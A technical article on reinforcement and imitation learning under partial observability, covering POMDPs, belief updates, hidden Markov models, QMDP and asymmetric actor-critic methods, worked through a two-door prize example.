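# Learning from experts and judges when the Markov property fails: partial observation, hidden state and hidden Markov models

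## States, observations, beliefs and hidden Markov models

Learning from experts and judges under partial observation is a group of machine learning problems in which a system learns how to act from a person or program that sees different information than it does. That person or program demonstrates the task, corrects the system's actions or compares its attempts. For example, an expert program inside a simulator can read the exact velocity of every joint of a robot that will later have only a camera. A person who compares two answers from a chatbot may see the answers but not the files the chatbot consulted. Most methods for learning to act assume the Markov property, which here means that the decision-maker sees everything about the present that bears on the future. When this assumption fails, a method that assigns credit or blame to single steps can teach the wrong behavior, even with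 a flawless expert and unlimited data.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision-maker that acts step by step in a world whose state it can see. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$; and a reward function $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the record of one run, and an episode is a run that ends. The decision-maker aims to collect as much total reward as possible, often with later rewards discounted.

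The Markov property is the condition

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0) = \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and likewise for the reward. The present state, with the action taken, determines the probabilities of what comes next, so the past adds nothing. Whether a description of the world has this property depends on what the description includes. The position of a thrown ball is not a Markov state, because two balls at the same point may be flying in opposite directions. Position and velocity together come much closer. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can make any process Markov by enlarging the state until it contains the whole past. The property is therefore less a fact about the world than about the description that a particular party has in hand.

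Two conveniences follow from it. A policy can ignore everything except the current state and still be optimal. And each action in each state has a definite value under a given policy, namely the expected total reward from that point on. Explicit credit assignment, which gives each step its own value, advantage or label, leans on the second of these. (The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.)

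### Taking the state away

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the four parts of the MDP, but the decision-maker can't see the state. The POMDP adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, which gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The true state still has the Markov property, but the sequence of observations generally does not.

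Hidden state is the part of the true state that a given party does not observe. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works from images. A single image does not show how fast the robot is moving or what is out of view. Murphy's example is a picture of a door, which could match many places in a building, each calling for a different action. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) describes a conversation with a language model, in which the observations are text and clicks, while the user's goals, beliefs and mood are hidden.

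The decision-maker does have its history, meaning all observations and actions so far in the episode. The history is always a Markov state, since it omits nothing that the decision-maker could know, but it is unwieldy. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that a policy that maps histories to actions grows exponentially with the length of the history.

### Two doors

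In the example used below, a learner faces two closed doors, left and right. One hides a prize and the other a danger, and the prize is equally likely to be behind either. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and either ends the episode. The learner can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and produces a sound that points to the prize door with probability 0.85 and to the other door otherwise. Or it can wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and no information. The example adapts the "tiger problem" of Kaelbling and colleagues, which has no waiting action and restarts after a door is opened.

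The learner's belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. Bayes' rule turns an old belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is a prediction, made by applying the transition function to the old probabilities. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how well it accounts for the learner's latest observation. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total of the numerators over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

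With two doors a single number is enough. Let $b$ be the probability that the prize is on the left. Listening does not move the prize, so the prediction step changes nothing, and a sound from the left gives

$$b' = \frac{0.85\, b}{0.85\, b + 0.15\,(1-b)}.$$

Starting from $b = 0.5$, the first such sound raises the belief to 0.85, the second to $0.7225 / 0.745$, or 0.970, and the third to 0.995. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds on the left door by 17/3, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. Waiting does not change the belief, because silence is equally likely in both states.

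| Agreeing sounds, none against | Odds on that door | Belief | Chance that the next sound agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 17 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 289 to 9 | 0.970 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 4,913 to 27 | 0.995 | 0.846 |

Now suppose the learner remembers only its latest observation, a sound from the left. If that was the first sound of the episode, the next one will also come from the left with probability 0.745. If one sound from the right came before it, the two cancel and the probability is 0.5. If one sound from the left came before it, the probability is 0.829. The latest observation is the same in all three cases, but the probability of the next one depends on the earlier sounds, so the observation is not a Markov state.

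The expected reward of opening the left door, $10b - 100(1-b)$, shows the same dependence. Right after a sound from the left, it is −45 if the previous sound disagreed, −6.5 if there was no previous sound, and about 6.7 if the previous sound agreed. A method that assigns a single value to opening the left door after a sound from the left is averaging over earlier histories, and the average shifts whenever the policy changes which histories occur. Zolnouri and Cayci similarly conclude that a reward model, a program that learns to score behavior, cannot distinguish such cases from the current observation alone, however much data it receives.

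### Why the belief is enough

The belief fixes this for two reasons. First, the probability of the next observation depends on the history only through $b$, since it is the sum of $O(o \mid s', a)\,T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$ over all pairs of states. Second, the new belief is a fixed function of the old belief, the action and that observation. Anyone who knows the current belief can therefore predict future beliefs just as well without the history. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the past. The expected reward is also a function of the belief, $\sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a)$, so the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. An optimal policy for this "belief MDP" is optimal for the original problem.

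A belief can take much less memory than the full history of observations. Ten sounds can arrive in 1,024 different orders, but the belief depends only on how many more came from one side than from the other, which leaves 11 possible values. Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough. The left door can be the best guess after either one sound or three from the same side, but the risk of opening it is very different in the two cases. How much a learner must remember also depends on the quality of its observations. In the original tiger problem with discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. When they lowered the reliability of the sounds from 0.85 to 0.65, the necessary lead rose to five.

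In most problems the hidden state also changes, so the prediction step matters. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. When it tries to step east, it moves east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If the first attempt does not bring it to the goal, its belief over the four squares goes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second attempt that also does not reach the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Most of the probability is now on the east end, even though the robot has seen only squares that look alike, because its actions and the absence of the goal are both evidence.

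All of this assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are correct. A learner that assumes the sounds are 95% reliable when they are less so will become too confident too soon, and its computed belief will no longer summarize the past correctly. Zolnouri and Cayci show that, in general, repeated updating can amplify such errors. Many practical systems train a neural network on all or part of the history instead of computing a belief, and rely on training to make the network's internal memory summarize the past.

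### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain of unseen states, each of which emits an observation. In speech recognition, for example, the words are the hidden states and the recorded sound wave is the observation. An HMM is a POMDP without actions or rewards, so its transition and observation functions do not depend on $a$. Removing $a$ from the belief update gives the standard filtering step for HMMs, known as the forward algorithm.

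| | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No choice of actions | Markov chain | Hidden Markov model |
| Choice of actions | Markov decision process | Partially observable Markov decision process |

If the learner at the two doors could only listen, it would face an HMM with two states that never change. Suppose instead that the prize switches doors with probability 0.1 between sounds. After a first sound from the left, the belief is again 0.85, but the possible switch lowers it to 0.78 before the second sound. A second sound from the left then raises it to 0.953, compared with 0.970 when the prize never moves, because older observations are weaker evidence about the current state when the state can change.

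HMMs matter for learning from experts because recordings have this form when the policy is fixed and uses a finite memory. The true state and the contents of the memory together form a Markov chain, and the recorded observations and actions are its emissions. An analyst can therefore fit an HMM to the recordings and estimate the hidden state. Filtering estimates the present state from the past, while smoothing estimates an earlier state from the entire recording, so the analyst can use evidence the learner did not yet have. At the two doors, a recording that ends with the prize shows where the prize was all along, which the learner could not have known while it was still listening.

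### Demonstrations, corrections and preferences

Demonstrations are recordings of an expert performing the task. The simplest way to use them is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the learner's policy to give high probability to the action the expert took at each recorded step. Each step is a separate training example. The expert chose the action based on what the expert saw, but the learner must produce it from its own observations or history.

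With corrections, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action, or a score, for the situations the learner reaches. A widely used procedure of this on-policy kind is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner runs, the expert labels the situations it reached, the labels are added to the training data, the learner is retrained, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the learner how to handle its own mistakes, including situations that a competent expert would never have entered. Song and colleagues use both methods to train simulated walking robots. Their expert program acts on the true state, while the learner that copies it sees only the last three images.

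Preferences ask less of the person who gives them. A judge looks at two trajectories, or two parts of trajectories, and says which is better. To turn these choices into a training signal, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each trajectory $\tau$ has a score $r(\tau)$ and the probability of preferring the first is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_1)}}{e^{r(\tau_1)} + e^{r(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))}}.$$

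Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The training procedure fits scores that make the recorded choices likely, then trains a policy to score well. A trajectory's score is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps. The comparisons constrain only differences between these sums, so they don't determine how to divide credit among a trajectory's steps. They also reflect luck as well as skill. Suppose a judge scores trajectories at the two doors by their actual payoff. A run that listens twice and then finds the prize scores 8, while a run that opens the right door by a random guess scores 10. The model gives the lucky run a 0.88 probability of winning the comparison.

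### Who lacks the information

The consequences of missing information depend on which party lacks it:

- The learner may see less than the expert. An expert who can see through the doors never needs to listen, and demonstrations from such an expert contain no listening.
- The judge may see less than the learner. Someone who watches only which door opens, and never hears the sounds, cannot distinguish a well-founded choice from a gamble.
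- The training algorithm may or may not see the hidden state. Song and colleagues separate the case in which it receives only observations, actions and rewards from the case in which a simulator also hands it the true state. The finished policy has to work from observations in both.

A system can have more than one of these gaps. Privileged information is information that the expert or the training procedure has but the learner will lack at deployment.

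### The limits of exact planning

Anyone who knows all the probabilities of a POMDP could in principle compute its belief MDP and solve it, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. With $n$ hidden states, the beliefs fill a continuous space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the best action can change anywhere in it. For an ordinary MDP, standard methods such as linear programming find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, carrying out an optimal policy step by step is most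 likely intractable.

These are worst-case results, and they still hold when the learner sees the true state during training. Song and colleagues note that learning a near-optimal policy remains as hard as planning in a POMDP whose probabilities are all known. Practical methods therefore depend on special structure in the problem. Sometimes a few recent observations identify the state almost completely, as in many video games, where early successful programs chose their moves from the last four frames. Sometimes the influence of old observations fades, so a short window gives nearly the same belief as the full history. A short window would fail in the two-door example because repeated waiting can push every sound out of it, but a running count of the sounds fully determines the belief.

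## Crediting single steps when the expert knows more

The value of a single step is a forecast of the reward that will follow it. Most methods for estimating this value compute each forecast from the next one, which saves a lot of data but relies on the Markov property. An expert who sees the true state can use these methods safely. Problems begin when a learner who sees less adopts the expert's values, or when a training procedure computes the learner's values from a state the learner cannot see.

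### Where the Markov property enters

Let $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ be the return from step $t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks later rewards. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the expected return, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the policy's own choice of action. Since $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$,

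$$\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[G_{t+1} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a] \\
&= R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathbb{E}[G_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1} = s', s_t = s, a_t = a] \\
&= R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines are routine. The third uses the Markov property to drop $s_t$ and $a_t$ from the condition, since given $s'$, what comes after doesn't depend on what came before. The result is the Bellman equation. If we replace states with observations, the first two lines still hold, but the third generally fails.

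Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the third line into a training rule. A critic, which is a program that estimates values, holds a current estimate $\hat V$. After each step the procedure computes the TD error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

and moves $\hat V(s_t)$ a small way in its direction. Correcting one estimate with another in this way is called bootstrapping. Once $\hat V$ is right, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage. An actor-critic method uses this to train the policy, or actor: it makes an action more likely when the error is positive and less likely when it is negative.

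*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a small example of what happens when an observation is used in place of the state. There are two labeled doors, with a treasure room behind the left one and a tiger's room behind the right one. A learner at a door can enter the room behind it or swap to the other door. Both rooms are dark, so they look the same from inside. The learner gets a reward of 1 per step forever in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger's room. Each episode starts at one of the two doors or in one of the two rooms, all four with equal probability.

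Under a policy that always enters, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is 9 at the left door and 0 at the right door. But TD learning on the latest observation computes both values from the single observation "dark", which is worth 5 on average, so it assigns 4.5 to each door. Lambrechts and colleagues call this discrepancy aliasing bias. It can reverse the ranking of actions. At the right door, the true values are 8.1 for swapping and 0 for entering, while the biased values are 4.05 and 4.5. More data doesn't help, because TD learning converges to these biased values. The label on the door is enough for the learner to act well without memory, so only the evaluation fails here.

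### Scoring the whole run

The bias shrinks if the procedure adds up real rewards over more steps before it bootstraps. With ten steps, it estimates the two doors' values at about 7.3 and 1.7. If it never bootstraps, it recovers the true values, 9 and 0.

The simplest method of this kind gives a whole run one score. If $J$ is the policy's expected return and $h_t$ the history at step $t$, then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G_0 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

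The probability of a run is a product of factors, some from the environment and some from the policy. Only the policy's factors depend on the parameters being trained, so the environment's factors drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. This holds whether the environment's factors depend only on the present or on the entire past, so the gradient formula doesn't require the Markov property.

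The drawback is variance. In the two-door problem of the previous section, with no discounting, the best policy listens until it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, then opens the door on that side. It is right 99.45% of the time, so opening the door is worth 9.40 on average. It listens 4.24 times on average, and each listen subtracts 1, which leaves 5.16. Requiring a lead of two sounds would leave 3.99, and a lead of four would leave 4.19.

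A learner that scores whole runs has to learn this from noisy totals. The best policy opens the wrong door about once in 183 runs, so more than half of all batches of 100 runs contain no mistake. The standard deviation of a single run's total is about 8.4, larger than the average total. Telling a lead of three from a lead of four takes a few hundred runs of each. When a mistake occurs, the low total also counts against every sensible decision to listen in that run. This is why practitioners want step-level values despite the risk of bias. The same choice arises when they train language models, where a step is a single token.

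### The expert's values at the two doors

An expert who can see the prize seems to solve the problem, since the expert's values need no noisy estimation. The expert opens the right door at once and collects 10. Waiting first reduces the total to 9.5, and listening first reduces it to 9.

| Action | Value if the prize is on the left | Value if the prize is on the right | Average at a belief of 0.5 |
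|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Open right | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Listen | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every number in the two middle columns is correct for the expert, but the learner cannot tell which column applies. It can only fit the average of the two, and on average waiting is best. Waiting leaves the belief at 0.5, so the learner faces the same averages at every step and waits forever, losing half a point each time.

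This learner would keep waiting even if it were given three agreeing sounds, after which the best policy would open the door. Opening would then be worth 9.40 on average, which is still less than 9.5. The learner would open the door only after a fourth agreeing sound, which raises the value of opening to 9.89.

The 9.5 is the 10 points for opening the right door minus half a point for waiting. The flaw is in the 10, which is correct only if whoever waits now will know the state at the next step, as the expert will but the learner won't. Because the expert's values are calculated as if all uncertainty were about to disappear, information adds nothing to them, and listening differs from waiting only in its larger penalty. For a learner that follows the best policy from the next step on, listening first is worth 5.16 and waiting first is worth 4.66.

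A test can easily miss this failure. Without the option to wait, the same averages favor listening at the start (9 against −45) and after a lead of two (9 against 6.68), and favor opening after a lead of three (9.40 against 9). This is exactly the best policy, even though the learner still places no value on information. It listens because listening is now the way to delay with the smallest penalty, and listening happens to provide information.

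### The QMDP approximation

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced this averaging as a deliberate shortcut for planning in a POMDP. Under the name QMDP, it solves the problem as if the state were visible, then picks the action with the highest average value under the current belief:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a),$$

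where $Q^*$ holds the values of an optimal policy that sees the state. The attraction is speed, since a fully visible problem is far easier to solve than a POMDP.

A learner can end up with this rule without ever computing a belief. Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, trained planning programs for drones and other robots by imitating a "clairvoyant oracle", a planner that knows the complete map during training. Their method is on-policy, and the oracle supplies the values of actions. The training objective is to choose actions that the oracle values highly:

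$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q^*(s_t, \pi(h_t)) \,\big].$$

The learner's choice can depend only on the history $h_t$, so it takes the same action in every state consistent with that history. The objective therefore depends only on the average of $Q^*(s,a)$ over those states. Because the learner generated the histories itself, the states occur in the proportions given by its belief, and the average is $\sum_s \Pr(s \mid h_t)\, Q^*(s,a)$, the same average used by the QMDP rule. Choudhury and colleagues describe this as imitating a "hallucinating oracle", an imaginary teacher that has only the learner's information and computes this average. Their performance guarantee compares the learner with that teacher, so how close the learner comes to the best possible policy depends on how good the teacher is.

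In their own problems the teacher was very good. One task was to find a path for a helicopter through a canyon within 200 milliseconds. A standard search algorithm, A*, examined 2,531 positions and took 7 seconds, while the trained program examined 18 and took a tenth of a second. Choudhury and colleagues explain that QMDP suits such searches because examining a promising position also reveals some of the map, so the learner gathers information by pursuing its goal.

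They also describe a case where this fails. A robot must leave a dark room whose door it cannot see, and turning on the light would reveal the door. The oracle already knows where the door is, so it gains nothing from the light. A learner trained on the oracle's guidance never turns on the light and searches for the door in the dark. Bagnell's *Learning by Cheating*, a lecture on robots trained by better-informed teachers, also warns that the method fails when the learner needs to explore explicitly.

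Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, tried to give a test for such cases that doesn't require solving the POMDP. They define the value of information as the expected gain from making an observation before choosing, which is never negative because a decision-maker can ignore the observation. They look for informative actions that an expert who sees the full state would never take. If the information from such an action is worth more than the action's cost, they argue, QMDP and its relatives will fall short. In one example, a drone searches a nine-cell grid for a car. It loses 1 point for each move and 2 for climbing to see the whole grid, and earns 100 for finding the car. If the drone starts in the center and the car is equally likely to be in any other cell, QMDP rates a blind step north half a point above the climb.

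The argument assumes that these methods never choose an action that is optimal in no state. That holds for a learner that copies the expert's actions, which at the two doors would mean opening one at random. It doesn't hold for a learner that averages the expert's values, because waiting has the highest average even though it is optimal in neither state. Arora and colleagues' version of the tiger problem has the same difficulty. Listening is perfectly reliable and has a reward of -1, while opening the safe door has a reward of 100 and opening the tiger's door has a reward of 0. They conclude that QMDP opens a door at random, but it would listen, because the averages are 50 for opening and 99 for listening. Their condition is a useful warning sign, but to find out whether a learner trained on values will skip the informative action, a developer also has to check whether some action with a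 smaller penalty postpones the decision.

### Critics that use the true state

Asymmetric actor-critic methods can use the true state without an expert. The critic receives the state from a simulator, while the actor receives only observations or the history. The finished policy doesn't need the critic, so it can run without access to the state. Unlike the expert's values, the critic's estimates are for the learner's own policy.

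The policy gradient for a learner that acts on histories is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \Big],$$

and it calls for values of histories. Many methods replace them with a critic $\hat V(s)$ that takes only the state. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, found two faults in this substitution.

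First, $V^\pi(s)$ generally has no definite meaning. The reward that follows a state depends on what the learner does there, which depends on the history. A critic would therefore have to average over all histories, of every length, that could have led to the state, but the problem defines no single probability distribution over them. At the two doors, the state "prize on the left" lasts for an entire run. For the policy that waits for a lead of three, TD learning gives this state a value of 5.16 and averaging the actual returns from every step gives 6.9, but neither is the correct value.

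Second, the state critic is usually biased even when its value is well defined. The learner's expected return is 5.16 at the start of the run and 9.40 when it has heard three agreeing sounds and is about to open a door. The state is the same at both moments, so the critic gives both the same value.

The effects on training follow from the TD error. Listening does not change the state, so $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ and $\hat V(s_t)$ cancel and the error is always −1, whatever the learner hears. The error for waiting is always −0.5. The table gives the average TD error for each first action under the same policy, with each critic trained by TD learning until it settles.

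| Critic's input | Listen | Wait | Open a door at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | −1 | −0.5 | −50.2 |
| History | 0 | −0.5 | −50.2 |
| History and state | 0 | −0.5 | −50.2 |

The state critic therefore pushes the learner from listening toward waiting, the same mistake that the expert's values produce. It also pushes the learner to open the door too early. With a lead of two sounds, the state critic gives opening the door an average error of +1.5, although the true advantage of opening is −1.2.

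Baisero and Amato's remedy is a critic $\hat V(h, s)$ that takes both the history and the state. The history determines how the learner will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. After a first sound from the left, for example, the learner's prospects are worth 7.05 if the prize really is on the left and 1.13 if it is on the right. Weighted by the belief of 0.85, these average 6.16, which is the value of the history. In general,

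$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,s,a).$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$ in the policy gradient doesn't contain the hidden state $s$, so replacing $Q^\pi(h,a)$ with $Q^\pi(h,s,a)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Single estimates vary with $s$, but this variation disappears as the belief about $s$ approaches certainty.

QMDP also averages state-dependent values over the belief, but it is unsound because its values, $Q^*(s,a)$, are computed as if an expert who sees the state takes over after the present step. Averaging $Q^\pi(h,s,a)$ is sound because those values are computed with the learner continuing on its own limited information, so the later rewards include the benefit of having listened.

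### How much the bias matters in practice

Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks that require a learner to gather or remember information, with 20 runs for each setting. The state critic was competitive on one task, failed completely on four, settled slowly on an inferior policy on two, and collapsed in performance partway through training on the last. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the others on all eight. In two of the tasks, a learner must visit a "priest" to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell, and only the learner trained with both inputs solved them. At the fork, the critic with both inputs gave a higher value if the learner had visited the priest, while the state critic gave the same value either way.

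Those tasks were chosen because they depend on memory, and state critics have done better elsewhere. Baisero and Amato prove that the bias vanishes if each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the learner acts on the latest observation alone. They point out that this was nearly true of the robot experiments that made asymmetric critics popular, in which each camera image showed the whole workspace. Some hidden state may also do little harm. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) compared a state critic with one that also receives the actor's memory, using a simulated chase. In an arena with a wall that blocks the view, the critic with memory did only marginally better.

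That second critic is also easier to build than one that must process the whole history. The paper proves that it gives the same unbiased gradient, because the actor's memory contains everything that determines the actor's next move. The proof also requires the critic to receive the state. A critic given only the actor's memory would generally be biased.

### Why the state helps at all

Baisero and Amato conjecture that giving the critic the state as well as the history can speed up learning because the state works as a hint. A critic must learn to compress a long history into something like a belief, and the true state is a random draw from that belief. They argue that, in principle, any other state drawn from the belief would work as well. They reject the explanation that the state makes the values more informative, since the history's value is already exactly what the correct gradient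 requires.

Lambrechts and colleagues give a different reason, which applies when the learner's memory loses information. Let $z$ be a limited memory, such as the last few observations. The memory alone is generally not a Markov state, but the pair $(s, z)$ is, because $z$ determines how the learner acts, $s$ determines how the environment responds, and together they determine the probabilities of the next pair. The Bellman equation therefore holds for a critic that takes both $s$ and $z$. In the dark-rooms example, such a critic could tell the treasure room from the tiger's room and would value the two doors correctly.

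They turn this into bounds on the critic's average error after $K$ training updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory and state:}\quad & \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} \\
\text{memory only:}\quad & \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}
\end{aligned}$$

The first term comes from finite training and shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$. The second reflects the limits of the formula that the critic uses to represent values. The third arises because the situations the critic bootstraps from differ in frequency from those it trains on. The fourth, which only the critic without the state incurs, is

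$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{km}\, \lVert \hat b_{km} - b_{km} \rVert_{\text{TV}} \,\Big|\, Z_0 = \cdot \right] \right\rVert_d .$$

Here $b$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b$ is the belief given only the memory, and $m$ is the number of real steps before the critic bootstraps. The inner distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to the same event. The outer norm averages over the situations the learner visits. The term is zero if the memory preserves the belief, and otherwise training cannot remove it.

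This does not prove that the state always helps, because the bounds are upper limits, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error. The analysis covers critics that are linear in fixed features and a memory whose update rule is fixed in advance, while most practical systems train a neural network's memory along with the policy. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that the result is still informative for those systems, since an untrained memory fails to tell many histories apart. They also note that when the procedure fits the policy's update to the estimated advantages, advantages that depend on the state can be harder to fit than those that don't, because the policy cannot respond to the state.

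Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. Their method first uses the true states to learn an approximate belief, then weights the critic's values by it. For POMDPs whose observations are sufficiently informative about the state, they prove that the data required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the computation slightly faster than polynomially. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) lists later extensions of the theory to critics that receive only part of the state and to trained memories, and notes that methods which use the state to learn a model of the environment still lack a comparable justification.

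All of these guarantees for $Q^\pi(h,s,a)$ depend on the policy gradient being linear in the values, so that averaging over hidden states before or after the update gives the same result. Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, shows that this equivalence does not hold for advantage-weighted regression, which trains a policy to repeat recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\beta$ is a constant. Lambrechts sees this difference as another reason to give the critic the state.

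The two-door example gives a reason for caution. Suppose the recordings come from a policy that nearly always waits for a lead of three but very occasionally opens a door at once, and let $\beta = 5$. With the state as an input to the critic, a blind opening has an advantage of 4.84 when it finds the prize and −105.16 when it doesn't. The corresponding weights are 2.63 and practically zero, which average 1.32. Listening has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so training favors opening blind. The exponential keeps the lucky openings and discards the unlucky ones, so the remaining data looks as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was. A critic that took only the history would give a blind opening an advantage of −50.16 and a weight close to zero.

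## What a learner copies from a better-informed expert

Behavior cloning does not estimate values, so it avoids the biases of critics. But the learner still has to predict actions that depend on information it lacks. Given enough data, it learns and acts on the average of the expert's behavior over everything it cannot see.

### The average and the loss that remains

Let $Z$ be what the learner observes and $R$ the privileged information. The expert takes action $a$ with probability $q(a \mid z, r)$, the learner with probability $p(a \mid z)$. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert to the learner, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Write $\bar q(a \mid z) = \sum_r P(r \mid z)\, q(a \mid z, r)$ for the expert's average behavior given $z$. Multiplying and dividing by $\bar q$ inside the logarithm splits the loss into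 two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid z,R) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid z)\big)
&= \sum_r P(r \mid z) \sum_a q(a \mid z,r) \log \frac{q(a \mid z,r)}{\bar q(a \mid z)} + \sum_a \bar q(a \mid z) \log \frac{\bar q(a \mid z)}{p(a \mid z)} \\
&= I(A; R \mid Z = z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(\cdot \mid z) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid z)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The learner controls only the KL term on the right, which vanishes when $p = \bar q$. The other term, which training cannot remove, is the conditional mutual information between the expert's action and $R$, or the number of bits $R$ adds about the action once $z is known. The copy's entropy exceeds the expert's average entropy by exactly this amount, so the copy's actions are more random than the expert's. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026)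 states the result for language models. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the same averaging for cross-entropy, the usual loss in behavior cloning, which differs from the KL divergence only by the expert's entropy.

At the two doors, $R$ is the location of the prize. The expert always opens the correct door, which is the left one in half of the episodes and the right one in the other half. Before any sound, the expert's average probability of opening each door is therefore 0.5, and the remaining loss is one bit. The copy never listens, because the expert never does. It opens a door at random, which is worth −45 on average, while the best policy for a learner that can listen is worth 5.16.

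Now suppose that the learner hears some sounds before the expert acts, without having to take any action to get them. The copy then opens each door with a probability equal to its belief that the door is the right one.

| Agreeing sounds | Copy's probability of opening that door | Remaining loss (bits) | Expected reward of the copy | Expected reward of always opening that door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
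| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 | −18.1 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

Averaging does little harm once the learner's observations nearly determine the hidden state. Some of the harm comes from sampling actions, since a copy that always took its most likely action would earn the amounts in the last column. Even that copy's agreement with the expert is limited by the information hidden from it. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) describes how a developer can measure this limit before training. For each recorded situation, the developer finds the others that look most similar to the learner and checks how often the expert acted the same way in them. With one sound at the two doors, the answer would be about 85%, whatever network the developer trains.

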